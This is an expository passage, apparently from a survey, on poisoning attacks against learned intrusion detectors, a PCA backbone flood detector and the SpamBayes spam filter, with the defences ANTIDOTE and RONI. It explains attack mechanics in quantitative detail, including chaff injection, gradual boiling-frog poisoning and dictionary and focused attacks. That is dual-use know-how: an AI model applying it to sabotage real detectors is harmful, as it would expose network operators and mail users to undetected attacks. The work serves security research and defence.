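Kloft and Laskov's statement that below the critical share the attack "fails even with infinite effort" is true of the expected displacement, but chance can move the centre further. For a 5% share and a window of 1,000, their bound on the variance allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, nearly half the cap. For a window of 100,000, the limit is 0.0024. With a short window, an attacker whose exploit lies just beyond the cap might therefore succeed by continuing until chance moves the centre far enough.

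### Stopping the learning when false alarms rise

The cap depends on the detector accepting every honest request. Once the region has moved, the detector discards some honest requests on the side away from the exploit. The discarded requests no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the training data rises above his share of the traffic. The centre then moves faster, and the detector discards more honest requests.

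Kloft and Laskov propose a guard against this. The operator monitors the false alarm rate and stops the learning if it exceeds a limit α. In their mathematical model, the detector also returns to its original, safe centre. With the guard in place, the cap on the expected displacement becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

If α is zero, the cap is the same as before. With α at 0.5% and a 5% share, it rises from 0.053 to 0.058, so the guard keeps the attacker close to the original cap. The proof also requires honest requests to be spread symmetrically about the centre along the line to the exploit. Some versions of the detector break this condition, but the bounds still held closely in the paper's experiments.

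To use the guard, the operator needs a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate, which means knowing which flagged requests were legitimate. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching new requests, for example for 24 hours, until there are enough for a confident estimate, and only then adding them to the model. With a 24-hour cache, the model can be up to a day out of date.

### Tests on recorded requests

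Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of traffic to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. Their normal data was 2,950 requests drawn at random from 145,069, which had an average length of 489 bytes. They generated 69 attacks with Metasploit, a toolkit security testers use to break into systems. The attacks fell into 20 classes, one for each exploit. Kloft and Laskov adjusted incidental details of the attacks, such as web addresses, to match the normal requests, so that the detector couldn't recognise the attacks by those details.

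An attacker can't send the best attack point directly, because he has to send bytes, and most combinations of 3-grams don't correspond to any sequence of bytes. Even finding the closest possible sequence is computationally intractable in general. Kloft and Laskov instead joined pieces of real requests in the right proportions, which works because the best attack point is always a combination of the training data and the direction of the exploit. The resulting requests can be conspicuously long. To keep the server from reacting to them, the attacker can put the pieces in the body of a GET request, which the server ignores, or in header fields that it doesn't recognise.

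In the first test, the attacker controlled all new traffic. The detector held 250 requests and used the nearest-out rule, since the other rules are easy to attack. Its radius excluded 0.1% of normal requests. The centre moved at a steady rate, about half as fast as the formula for average-out predicts, which the authors attribute to approximations in building the requests. In the 2012 journal version, Kloft and Laskov report that the attacker had to overwrite 2% to 35% of the stored points, or 5 to about 88 requests, which an attacker could send in seconds if there were no honest traffic.

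They calculated the critical share for each exploit, using a training set of 1,000 requests. It ranges from 5.5% for the ALT-N exploit to 15.2% for WebDAV. Five of the 20 exploits need less than 10% of the traffic, and the other 15 need between 13.2% and 15.2%. The journal article's text gives the range as 5% to 20%, but nothing in its table exceeds 15.2%. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) has the same critical values and gives the range as 5% to 15%, which fits them better.

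To check the calculation, they simulated attacks on an average-out detector with the two exploits at the ends of the range:

| Exploit | Predicted critical share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin Overflow | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV exploit | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions leave out the small allowance for false alarms. With the guard set at 0.5%, the bound gives critical shares of about 5.0% and 14.8%, which also fit the results. This is good evidence that the formula describes the detector correctly, but weaker evidence about a live website, because the honest requests came at random from a fixed pool and normal traffic could not change during the attack.

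The authors chose the 0.5% limit from another simulation with the WebDAV exploit, in which they recorded the highest false alarm rate over 10,000 steps for different shares of the traffic. They wanted a limit high enough to avoid disrupting normal operation but low enough to expose an attack. They measured the rate on only 500 requests, and 0.5% of 500 is 2.5, so the guard's decision would have depended on whether the detector flagged two requests or three. A real site could use far more requests if somebody could tell which ones were legitimate.

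Kloft and Laskov argue that an attacker would need exorbitant resources to reach a share this large on a highly visible site. Even with the same detector, the difficulty depends on how busy the site is. The Fraunhofer server received about 14,500 requests a day, so the WebDAV exploit would have needed about 2,600 hostile requests a day, or fewer than two a minute, which one ordinary computer can easily send. On a site with 100 million honest requests a day, the attacker would need to send 17.9 million, probably from many different addresses to avoid notice.

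### Adapting to honest change

An operator can slow the attacker by lengthening the window, but this slows the detector's response to legitimate changes in traffic by the same factor. Suppose the owner redesigns a site and its normal requests move to a new average, still inside the accepted region. An average-out detector covers about 63% of the gap after n requests, where n is the window length. On the Fraunhofer server, that would take about 100 minutes with a window of 1,000 and about a week with a window of 100,000. The longer window also raises the number of points that an attacker with full control needs for the WebDAV exploit from 179 to 17,900.

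A longer window doesn't raise the critical share, because the cap doesn't depend on n. An attacker with 16% of the traffic still succeeds eventually, though the longer window makes the attack take 100 times as long. The delay helps the defender only if someone notices the attack.

Keeping every request is the extreme case of this trade-off between resisting poisoning and adapting to legitimate changes in traffic. After ten days, the Fraunhofer detector would hold 145,069 requests, and an attacker with full control would need about 28,400 more to get the WebDAV exploit through. But if legitimate traffic then changed, the centre would take another ten days to move halfway to the new average, or another year if the detector had already run for a year. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest a large fixed window as a compromise.

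Similarly, if a redesign moves many legitimate requests outside the accepted region, the false alarm rate rises and the false-alarm guard stops the detector from learning just when it needs to. Even without the guard, the detector would discard these requests as anomalies and never learn from them. Either way, someone has to confirm that the change is harmless and retrain the model.

An attacker could also trigger the guard. If the operator counts every unexplained alarm as false, the attacker can send junk that raises alarms until the learning stops. The model then grows steadily older, though this doesn't get the attacker's exploit accepted. Kloft and Laskov don't analyze junk attacks of this kind.

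### Where the assumptions may fail

The analysis starts from a clean model. If the operator collects the first training set from live traffic, an attacker may already be contributing to it, with no earlier model to reject his points. He could send copies of the exploit. If these make up a fraction f of the first training set, the exploit's distance from the centre shrinks from 1.179 radii to 1.179(1 − f). It falls inside an unchanged radius when f reaches 15.2%, the same critical share as before. He doesn't have to work out where the edge is, but anyone who inspects the training data could find the exploit itself.

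The cap also assumes that ν is constant, but honest traffic varies through the day. Suppose an attacker sends 2 requests for every 98 honest ones in the afternoon, and honest traffic falls to a tenth of that at night. If he keeps sending at the same rate, his share of traffic rises from 2% to 17%, above the critical share for every exploit tested. On a site busy enough to refill its window two or three times a night, he could finish the attack before morning. A window that covers several whole days would average out the quiet hours.

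Drift in normal traffic can also help the attacker, because the centre follows the honest average and his displacement is added to that. If normal traffic moves 0.1 radii towards the WebDAV exploit, he has to move the centre only another 0.079 radii, and the critical share falls from 15.2% to 7.3%. If normal traffic moves the other way, he needs a larger share.

The attacker may also be able to combine poisoning with changes to the exploit. Kloft and Laskov mention "blending" attacks, which pad a harmful request until its byte counts look normal, but they treat them as a separate problem. If padding halved the WebDAV exploit's distance to about 0.09 radii, the attacker would need to control only about 8% of the traffic to poison the detector into accepting it.

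On the other hand, assuming that the attacker knows the exact centre may overstate his power. The assumption relies on eavesdropping, which was easier when Kloft and Laskov wrote because much web traffic was unencrypted. Most websites now use HTTPS, which encrypts requests so that an eavesdropper on the network can't read them. The attacker can still browse the site and study his own browser's requests, but he can't see which pages other visitors prefer or what they type.

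Not knowing exactly where the edge lies hinders the attacker, though perhaps not much. He may place his points only 0.8 radii from the centre so that the detector doesn't flag them. Each point then moves the centre four-fifths as far as one placed at the edge. With full control and n = 1,000, he needs 224 points for the WebDAV exploit instead of 179, and his critical share rises from 15.2% to 18.3%.

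Encryption affects the defender more directly. A sensor on the network receives bytes that look random whether the request is harmless or not, so neither PAYL nor a 3-gram detector can learn anything useful from them. The detector has to run where the traffic is decrypted, either on the web server or on a proxy in front of it. The requests are readable there, and the poisoning formulas apply as before.

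Many sites already run a web application firewall at that point. These firewalls rely largely on fixed rules that recognise known kinds of attack, so the formulas matter only for those that also learn a site's normal requests from live traffic. The distances in the experiments are less likely to carry over, because they come from one institute's server and old exploits, six of them for Microsoft's IIS web server, including versions from around 2000. To find the critical share for a site today, its operator would have to remeasure the distances with current exploits and the site's own traffic.

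## How a backbone traffic detector was poisoned and repaired

Encryption hides the contents of a web request but not the volume of traffic on a link, so internet providers can still watch for unusual volumes. These can come from a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a victim with traffic until it can't serve anyone else. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) proposed a detector for such floods, which many researchers later extended. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed that an attacker could make the detector miss floods by sending extra traffic during its training, and proposed a repair.

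### Finding a flood from link volumes

A backbone network connects points of presence, the sites where traffic enters and leaves it. A flow is all the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another, and each link carries many flows. A flood may cause a sharp spike in its own flow but be barely visible on the busy links that carry it. Measuring each flow separately takes a lot of resources, but routers already count the bytes on each link. Lakhina and colleagues therefore use only the link counts, and combine the counts from each ten-minute interval into a vector y with one number per link.

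Most links get busier and quieter together as people wake and sleep. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such common patterns. Its first component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. The two backbones in the study had 41 and 49 links, but three or four components captured the vast majority of the variation. The detector treats the first four as the normal subspace and scores a reading by its distance from that subspace.

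After subtracting each link's average from y, the detector computes the residual

ỹ = (I − PPᵀ)y,

where the columns of P are the normal directions, PPᵀy is the part of the reading that they explain, and I is the identity matrix. It raises an alarm if the squared length of ỹ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a network has two links, A and B, which each carry 100 units on average and always rise and fall together. The only normal direction is (1, 1)/√2. In a busy hour both links carry 130, a deviation of (30, 30), which lies along the normal direction, so the residual is zero. A flood that raises B alone to 130 gives a deviation of (0, 30). The part along the normal direction is (15, 15), so the residual is (−15, 15) and the score is 15² + 15² = 450. With a threshold of 200, the detector flags the flood but not the busy hour, even though the busy hour added twice as much traffic.

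To test the method, Lakhina and colleagues needed a list of real anomalies in three weeks of traffic. They made two lists by running standard smoothing methods on the individual flows, which the detector didn't see. Judged by the first list, the detector found 21 of 26 large anomalies and raised 11 false alarms, so 66% of its alarms counted as real. Judged by the second, it found 9 of 12 and raised 23 false alarms, so only 28% did. After inspecting the false alarms, they concluded that most were anomalies whose size the smoothing methods had underestimated.

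They also noticed that anomalies are harder to detect in flows that vary a lot, because the normal subspace tends to line up with those flows. Rubinstein and colleagues' attack deliberately creates this variation.

### Adding traffic to hide a later flood

The attacker in Rubinstein and colleagues' study controls customers' machines or a router at one point of presence. He has append permission, as defined earlier. He can add traffic, which the researchers call chaff, but can't delay or remove other people's traffic or falsify the routers' counts. The detector retrains every week, so he sends chaff for a week along the flow he plans to flood.

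In the two-link example, suppose legitimate traffic on each link has a standard deviation of 20. The attacker adds 125 units to B in a random 4% of the training intervals. This raises B's average by only 5%, but it raises B's variance from 400 to 1,000 and turns the direction of greatest variation from (1, 1) to (1, 2). A flood that puts B alone 30 above its new average now leaves a residual of (−12, 6) and scores 180, below the threshold. A busy hour that puts both links 30 above their new averages also scores 180, so no threshold can separate the two.

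How well the attacker chooses his moments depends on what he knows. With no knowledge of the traffic, he adds a fixed amount at random times. With local knowledge, he can see the current traffic y on the link where his chaff enters, and he adds

c = (max{0, y − α})^θ,

where α is usually that link's average and θ sets the strength of the attack. He therefore adds nothing when the link is quiet and most when it is busiest, which stretches the variation that already exists.

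An attacker with global knowledge knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Rubinstein and colleagues consider this unrealistic and include it to find the limits of the attack. Their approximate solution puts all the chaff on the links of the flow the attacker will later flood, even though the largest flows dominate the components. The derivation assumes a regular spread of traffic that real networks don't have, so it doesn't rule out a better attack.

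The researchers tested the attacks on traffic recorded in 2004 from Abilene, a backbone that connected American universities. Abilene had 12 points of presence and therefore 144 flows, counting those that enter and leave at the same site. The researchers trained the detector on one poisoned week, then simulated a flood in every flow during each of the following week's 2,016 five-minute intervals, for a total of 290,304 floods.

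| Attacker | What he knows | Miss rate after chaff raises average traffic on the flow's links by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – | 3.67% (no chaff) |
| Uninformed | Nothing about the traffic | Lowest of the three attacks |
| Locally informed | Current traffic on one link | 28% |
| Globally informed | Present and future traffic on all links | 38% |

With about 30% more traffic, the globally informed attacker's success rate reached 90%, though that much chaff might itself attract attention. An earlier version of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reported that the local attack had a 24% miss rate at 10% chaff. Just 4% chaff was enough to double the original miss rate, so an attacker with only local knowledge can still mount a serious attack.

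Rubinstein and colleagues point out that an attacker who fails can try again in another interval. However, each failure raises an alarm, and an hour-long flood would have to pass 12 checks in a row. A 28% chance of passing one check is therefore more useful for short bursts than for long floods.

As the chaff increases, the detector's false alarm rate falls along with its detection rate. The operator may welcome fewer false alarms, and Kloft and Laskov's false-alarm guard would not detect this attack. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because at 20% chaff the average trade-off between detection and false alarms was already close to that of random guessing.

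### Poisoning over several weeks

The detector excludes flagged anomalies from the next week's training data, which should remove the most conspicuous chaff. In the two-link example, it would have flagged the bursts of 125 units. The attacker can avoid detection with a boiling-frog attack, starting with a little chaff and adding more each week. The chaff then gradually rotates the normal subspace instead of moving a centroid.

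Rubinstein and colleagues tried four schedules, in which average traffic on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. After three weeks, the miss rate reached 50% with 5% weekly growth and exceeded 70% with 15% growth. The detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff in the three slower schedules. It rejected more at first in the fastest schedule, but after a month its rejection rate was almost as low as in the others.

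*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper on the same attacks, describes the gradual version as using much less chaff but taking moderately longer. The saving is small when measured against the original traffic level. Reaching a 50% miss rate in a single week takes an increase of roughly 18%, while three weekly increases of 5%, if they compound, leave traffic about 16% above its original level. The attacker mainly benefits because traffic never jumps by more than 5% from one week to the next. An operator who compared each week with the original level could still notice the rise.

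These figures come from simulated weeks, because the real Abilene traffic changed too much for the PCA detector to work consistently from one week to the next. The researchers fitted a model of daily cycles, noise and occasional spikes to one real week and used the model to generate the others. They argue that failing under these conditions is strong evidence against the detector, since stable traffic should be easy for it to handle. This is a fair criticism of PCA, but it leaves the speed of a real attack uncertain. On a changing network, drift could hide the chaff or undo its effect, and an attacker may not need to poison a detector that already fails under ordinary drift.

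*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives further evidence that the detector was fragile even without an attacker. Its performance depended heavily on how many components the operator chose, and routing failures could contaminate the normal subspace. The detector could also miss floods on some flows. Over 24 weeks of Abilene data, the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles were consistently so close to the normal subspace that a flood along them would have left little residual.

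### A PCA that ignores rare extremes

PCA is easy to poison because it finds the direction of greatest variance, and variance squares each deviation, so a few extreme readings can dominate it. ANTIDOTE, the repaired detector, instead measures spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the readings' distances from their own median. It multiplies this by 1.486 to match the standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve.

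For the readings 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the standard deviation is 1.58 and the scaled median absolute deviation is 1.49. If the attacker changes 102 to 202, the standard deviation rises to 45.9 but the scaled median absolute deviation stays at 1.49. In the two-link example, 96% of the training intervals contain no chaff, so the direction with the greatest median absolute deviation stays close to (1, 1).

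No efficient method is known for finding that direction exactly among dozens of links. ANTIDOTE uses an approximate search called PCA-GRID, which Croux and colleagues developed:

1. It centres the data on the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all readings, because chaff can also shift an average.
2. It starts with one candidate direction and tries a range of angles between it and each link's axis, keeping whichever direction gives the greatest spread.
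3. It repeats this over narrower ranges of angles until it has a good approximation.
4. It removes the variation along that direction from the data and searches for the next one.

The new subspace also needs a new threshold. The original rule assumes that residuals roughly follow a bell curve, but Rubinstein and colleagues found many more large residuals than a bell curve predicts. The old rule set the threshold for the PCA-GRID subspace so low that it would have flagged too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE instead models the squared residuals with a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values. It fits the distribution using their median and median absolute deviation, so that a few poisoned readings can't raise the threshold much.

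Nelson reports that with 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the trade-off between detection and false alarms became much worse for ordinary PCA but only slightly worse for ANTIDOTE. ANTIDOTE also rejected more of the chaff and protected nearly all of the 144 flows. It removed the blind spot between Chicago and Los Angeles, though a flow at Washington remained moderately exposed under both methods. On clean data, ANTIDOTE's miss and false alarm rates were slightly worse than PCA's, a difference Nelson calls insignificant.

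The repair is limited by its use of medians. An attacker must control half of the readings to move a median as far as he likes, but he can move it some distance with fewer. The locally informed attacker already adds chaff whenever a link is busier than average, which may be close to half the time. The attacks in the study were also designed to increase variance, which is what ordinary PCA measures. An attacker who knew that the operator used ANTIDOTE might send smaller amounts of chaff in more intervals, since the median largely ignores rare bursts. ANTIDOTE's good results in the study are therefore weaker evidence of how it would perform against attacks designed to defeat it.

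Other detectors may also resist contamination better than PCA. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* finds that an autoencoder retrained on contaminated data is less affected than PCA.

### Why intrusion detection suits machine learning badly

Network operators were slow to adopt learned detectors mainly for reasons other than poisoning. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, observed that operators rarely used anomaly detection despite extensive research on it. They argued that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds, such as recommending products or reading characters, which involve finding things similar to known examples. An anomaly detector has to recognise things unlike anything it has seen, and it can treat them all as attacks only in a closed world, where the training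 data cover every kind of normal behaviour.

Traffic on real networks varies enormously, and new programs and misconfigured machines produce harmless oddities all the time. Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in book recommendation, because an analyst may spend hours on a false alarm and a missed attack can do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between an unusual reading and a report an operator can act on. If an alarm only marks traffic as abnormal, the analyst still has to work out whether it matters.

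They still saw a use for machine learning, but recommended giving a detector a narrow task and finding out exactly what it responds to. The subspace detector fits this advice better than most. It detects only changes in volume, works on the combined traffic of many users, which is steadier than that of one machine, and estimates the size of an anomaly and which flow caused it. It still can't distinguish a flood from a sudden crowd of legitimate visitors. Its trouble with Abilene's changing traffic also supports their view that normal behaviour is hard to define, even on a large network.

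### Flaws in the test data

Providers seldom publish real traffic, because it contains private information, so many researchers have relied on a few public data sets. For years the most popular was KDD Cup 99, which came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's 1998 simulation of a US Air Force network. Mahoney and Chan found that some values of a routine packet-header field in the laboratory's 1999 data occurred only in attacks. A detector could score well by learning this quirk of the simulation and then fail on a real network. In 2009 Tavallaee and colleagues found that about 78% of the records in the KDD training set were duplicates, which favours detectors that recognise a few very common attacks.

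Tavallaee and colleagues responded by publishing NSL-KDD, a version without the duplicates. They accepted that it still might not represent real networks, but argued that researchers need a common data set to compare their methods. That justifies using NSL-KDD to rank detectors, but not to predict how many false alarms one would raise in an office. Newer data sets have had problems too. In 2021 Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen found errors in CICIDS2017, a widely used collection of simulated attacks, and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of its traffic records. Researchers can now use their corrected version, but the errors still affect earlier results.

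The Abilene experiments avoid some of these faults because the background traffic was real, but the floods were artificial and all had the same volume, whatever the size of the flow. Rubinstein and colleagues also chose the two weeks on which ordinary PCA had missed the fewest floods. They defend using artificial floods to compare the two detectors and stay consistent with earlier studies. Their evidence that ANTIDOTE resists these attacks better than PCA is therefore stronger than their evidence for any particular miss rate.

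### Use in 2025 and 2026

Learned detectors are now much more common than when Sommer and Paxson wrote. Companies such as Darktrace and Vectra AI sell products that model the usual behaviour of a customer's devices and report departures from it. In 2025 the research firm Gartner published its first comparison of companies selling such products, which the industry calls "network detection and response". These products usually combine anomaly scores with signatures, classifiers trained on known attacks, and rules that group related alarms, so their sales aren't evidence that anomaly detection alone finds intrusions. Signature-based programs such as Suricata and Snort are also still widely used.

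Learned baselines are well established in the narrower task of protecting against floods. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, describes a service that builds a profile of each customer's traffic from the previous seven days, recalculates it daily and looks for departures from it. An attacker who can send traffic to a protected site can therefore influence its baseline. The window is as long as the one in the Abilene study, but the method is different, so the study's miss rates don't apply to Cloudflare's service.

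## How spam filters learn from hostile mail

Anyone who knows an e-mail address can send mail to it, and a spam filter that learns from incoming mail may train on that mail. A spammer therefore has append permission, like the attackers in the last two sections. But most spam filters learn from labelled examples of both spam and legitimate mail, so the effect of a message also depends on its label. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that messages can ruin a filter even when its owner correctly labels them as spam.

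### Filters that learn only from legitimate mail

A few experimental filters are true anomaly detectors. In *Anomaly-Based Spam Filtering* (2011), Santos, Laorden and colleagues presented theirs as the first. They wanted to save the work of labelling spam, and suggested that a filter could train on a user's inbox alone.

The filter drops words such as "the" and "is", then weights each remaining word by how often it occurs in the message and how rare it is in the whole collection. Each message becomes a point with one coordinate per word. The filter measures the distance from a new message to every stored legitimate one and uses the smallest, average or largest distance as its score. Using the smallest distance makes it a nearest-neighbour detector.

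They tested it on two public collections, training on four-fifths of the legitimate mail and testing on the remaining fifth together with all the spam. These were the best results:

| Collection | Legitimate messages | Spam messages | Spam caught | Share of alarms that were spam | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 4,150 | 1,896 | 93.9% | 95.4% | about 10% |
| Ling Spam | 2,412 | 480 | 91.6% | 92.8% | about 7% |

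The last column can be calculated from the others and the size of the test sets. Few people would accept a filter that hides one legitimate message in ten. A higher threshold on the SpamAssassin mail cuts the false alarm rate to a little over 1%, but the filter then catches only 54% of the spam. Even these figures make the filter look better than it is, because Santos and colleagues picked the best of ten thresholds using the same messages they tested on. They also used labelled spam to choose which words to count, so the filter didn't learn from legitimate mail alone.

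Laorden Gómez (2012), in *Semantic-Aware Unsolicited Mail Filtering with Reduction of Labelling Efforts*, tried treating spam as the normal class and legitimate mail as the anomaly, because over 85% of all e-mail was spam at the time. He also added a third collection and used clustering to store fewer messages, which makes the filter faster. Laorden, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues (2014) published a longer account of the work in *Study on the effectiveness of anomaly detection for spam filtering*.

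After its words have been chosen, this kind of filter learns nothing from mail labelled as spam, so the attacks described below would not work on it directly. But under the smallest-distance rule, it is as vulnerable as IMS to contaminated training data, because one spam message left in the inbox could let through a whole campaign of copies. Santos and colleagues didn't test this, but they acknowledge that spammers could evade the filter by using synonyms or appending words typical of legitimate mail.

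### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes is a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008. It compares evidence for spam with evidence for legitimate mail, and sorts messages into spam, legitimate and "unsure". It first splits the header and body into tokens, which are mostly words. For each word it computes

p = a/(a + b),

where a is the share of spam training messages that contain the word and b is the share of legitimate ones. A word that has appeared only once would get a score of 0 or 1, which is too confident, so SpamBayes mixes p with a starting guess x:

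f = (sx + Np)/(s + N).

Here N is the number of training messages that contain the word and s is the weight of the guess.

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, with x = 0.5 and s = 1. The word "budget" appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, so a is 1%, b is 10%, and f is 0.09. The word "orchard" appears in 25 legitimate messages and no spam, so its p is 0, but the starting guess raises f to 0.02.

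To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6, and computes

I = (1 + H − S)/2.

H is the probability that the same number of scores, drawn at random between 0 and 1, would have a smaller product than the message's word scores. S is the same probability with 1 − f in place of f. H is close to 1 for a message full of spam words, and S is close to 1 for a message full of innocent ones. By default, the filter labels a message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and unsure in between. If "budget" and "orchard" are the only telling words in a message, H is 0.01, S is 0.99 and I is 0.01, so the message reaches the inbox.

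### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains SpamBayes regularly, for instance weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write whatever he likes in the body of a message but can't choose its header, and the organisation always labels his messages as spam in training. He fills them with ordinary words. After retraining, the filter treats those words as evidence of spam and starts to keep legitimate mail that contains them out of the inbox. If users lose enough mail this way, they switch the filter off and see all the spam, including his advertisements.

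If the attacker sends the filter in the example 101 messages, each containing both "budget" and "orchard", the score of "budget" rises only from 0.09 to 0.23, but that of "orchard" rises from 0.02 to 0.80. The message with both words now scores 0.52, which the filter labels "unsure". A message whose informative words are three rare ones like "orchard" goes from almost 0 to 0.91, and the filter treats it as spam.

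The 101 messages make up only 1% of the training set and 2% of the spam. But "orchard" occurs in 0.5% of the legitimate mail, so its presence in 2% of the spam is enough to make it look like a spam word. Most words in a language are rare, and a message usually contains several rare words.

Nelson and colleagues drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection built around the e-mail of the energy company Enron. They tried two word lists, one from an English spelling dictionary with 98,568 words and one of the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, a network of discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings, and 101 attack messages using it made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers also simulated an ideal attack that included every possible word, which soon made the filter send all legitimate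 mail to the spam folder.

A filter is of little use to someone who has to search the spam and unsure folders for a third of their mail, so "unusable" is a fair description. The figure of 1% is less impressive than it sounds because it counts messages rather than words. Each attack message is very long, so the attacker needs few of them. At 204 messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. By the same proportion, 101 messages would supply about three-quarters of all the tokens in the training set.

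How the owner trains the filter also matters. Tim Peters, one of SpamBayes's main developers, reported on the project's mailing list that every method he tested worked well, including training only on mistakes and letting the filter train on its own decisions (Peters 2003, *spambayes fronting a mailing list?*). A filter trained only on its mistakes wouldn't learn from any attack message it already recognised as spam. But Nelson and colleagues argue that an attacker might design messages that the filter gets wrong at first, though they didn't test this.

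### Blocking one expected message

In the focused attack, the attacker wants to stop one particular message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends the victim spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their staff, so that the filter hides the rivals' bids. The contractor doesn't need a dictionary. Because the rest of the victim's mail arrives as usual, the victim has little reason to suspect the filter.

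The researchers picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and used a mailbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They varied how many of the target's words the attacker guessed correctly. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets, and a well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox about 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. Twenty targets is a small sample, so these percentages are rough. The paper also gives 300 messages as 16% of the original mailbox, but the correct figure is 6%.

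The attack works even when the attacker guesses only some of the words, because the words he includes rise steeply in score, while the words he misses fall only slightly.

Words that the victim has never received are the easiest to poison. If a rival's product name appears in 300 attack messages and no legitimate ones, its score under the settings above is 0.998. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy makes the same point about words that are about to become common. An attacker could have poisoned "Fahrenheit" just before the release of Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*. The attack would work less well on a word that had often appeared in the user's legitimate mail.

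Neither attack gets spam into the inbox while the filter stays on. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added a third attack that does. The 2008 paper had already noted that attackers could do more if they could get their messages labelled as legitimate.

### Two defences

Nelson and colleagues called their first defence Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before training on a message, the filter tests what the message would do to it:

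1. It draws 20 messages at random from the existing training mail, and another 50 for testing.
2. It trains one copy of the filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. It counts how many more legitimate test messages the second copy gets wrong.
4. It repeats this with five random draws and rejects the new message if the average damage is too great.

The researchers tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, 15 times each. Every kind of attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between the two values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

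This result is promising, but the test was small. Only about 25 of the 50 test messages were legitimate, and the gap between the two groups was 2.4 messages. An attacker who knew about RONI could split the dictionary among many messages, so that each did less damage and perhaps fell below the cut-off. The attack would then need more messages, which removes much of its advantage.

RONI failed against the focused attack, and a larger test would probably not change that, because the attack targets a message that has not arrived yet. The filter cannot measure the damage unless some of the existing mail resembles that message.

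The second defence adjusts the two thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher. The filter trains on half of its mail, scores the other half, and counts the errors each possible threshold would cause. It puts the lower threshold where 5% of the errors are spam scoring too low and 95% are legitimate mail scoring too high, and the upper threshold where those proportions are reversed. The researchers also tried 10% and 90%.

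With these thresholds, SpamBayes classified no legitimate mail as spam at any stage of the attack, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mailbox. In their conclusion, the researchers list this method among their "successful defenses", but a user would have to sort nearly all the spam by hand, which is close to what the attacker wanted.

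### Whether spammers poisoned filters in practice

Spammers were adding random words to their messages years before the 2008 study, and the industry called this "Bayesian poisoning". The name covered evasion as well as true poisoning, and most of the added words were meant only to get the message containing them past the filter.

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the evidence on both for the trade journal *Virus Bulletin*. Graham-Cumming, who had written a learning filter called POPFile, noticed that companies' opinions matched the products they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software, whose filter was Bayesian, said it had little or no effect.

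The evidence on evasion was mixed. When Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. Wittel and Wu reported in 2004 that adding 100 random words or 50 common ones would get spam past SpamBayes, but not past another filter, CRM-114. On the SpamBayes developers' list, Montanaro (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, was puzzled by the filter's poor result because common words should score between 0.4 and 0.6 and be ignored. Pitt (2004) replied that the test messages had lost almost all their header information, which real mail always carries. He also expected common words to become neutral or even "spammy" once enough spam contained them.

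Pitt's last remark nearly describes the dictionary attack, but he offered it as a reason not to worry. In December 2003, Kindred asked on the SpamBayes lists, in *Is this a sign of future problems ?*, whether word-stuffed spam might be a kind of denial-of-service attack, meant to make the filter treat everything as spam. Peters, whom Coe (2003) quotes from the same discussion, thought that users who trained the filter on spam as legitimate mail would get bad results and have only themselves to blame. The 2008 experiments showed that the dictionary attack damages the filter even when the training mail is labeled correctly.

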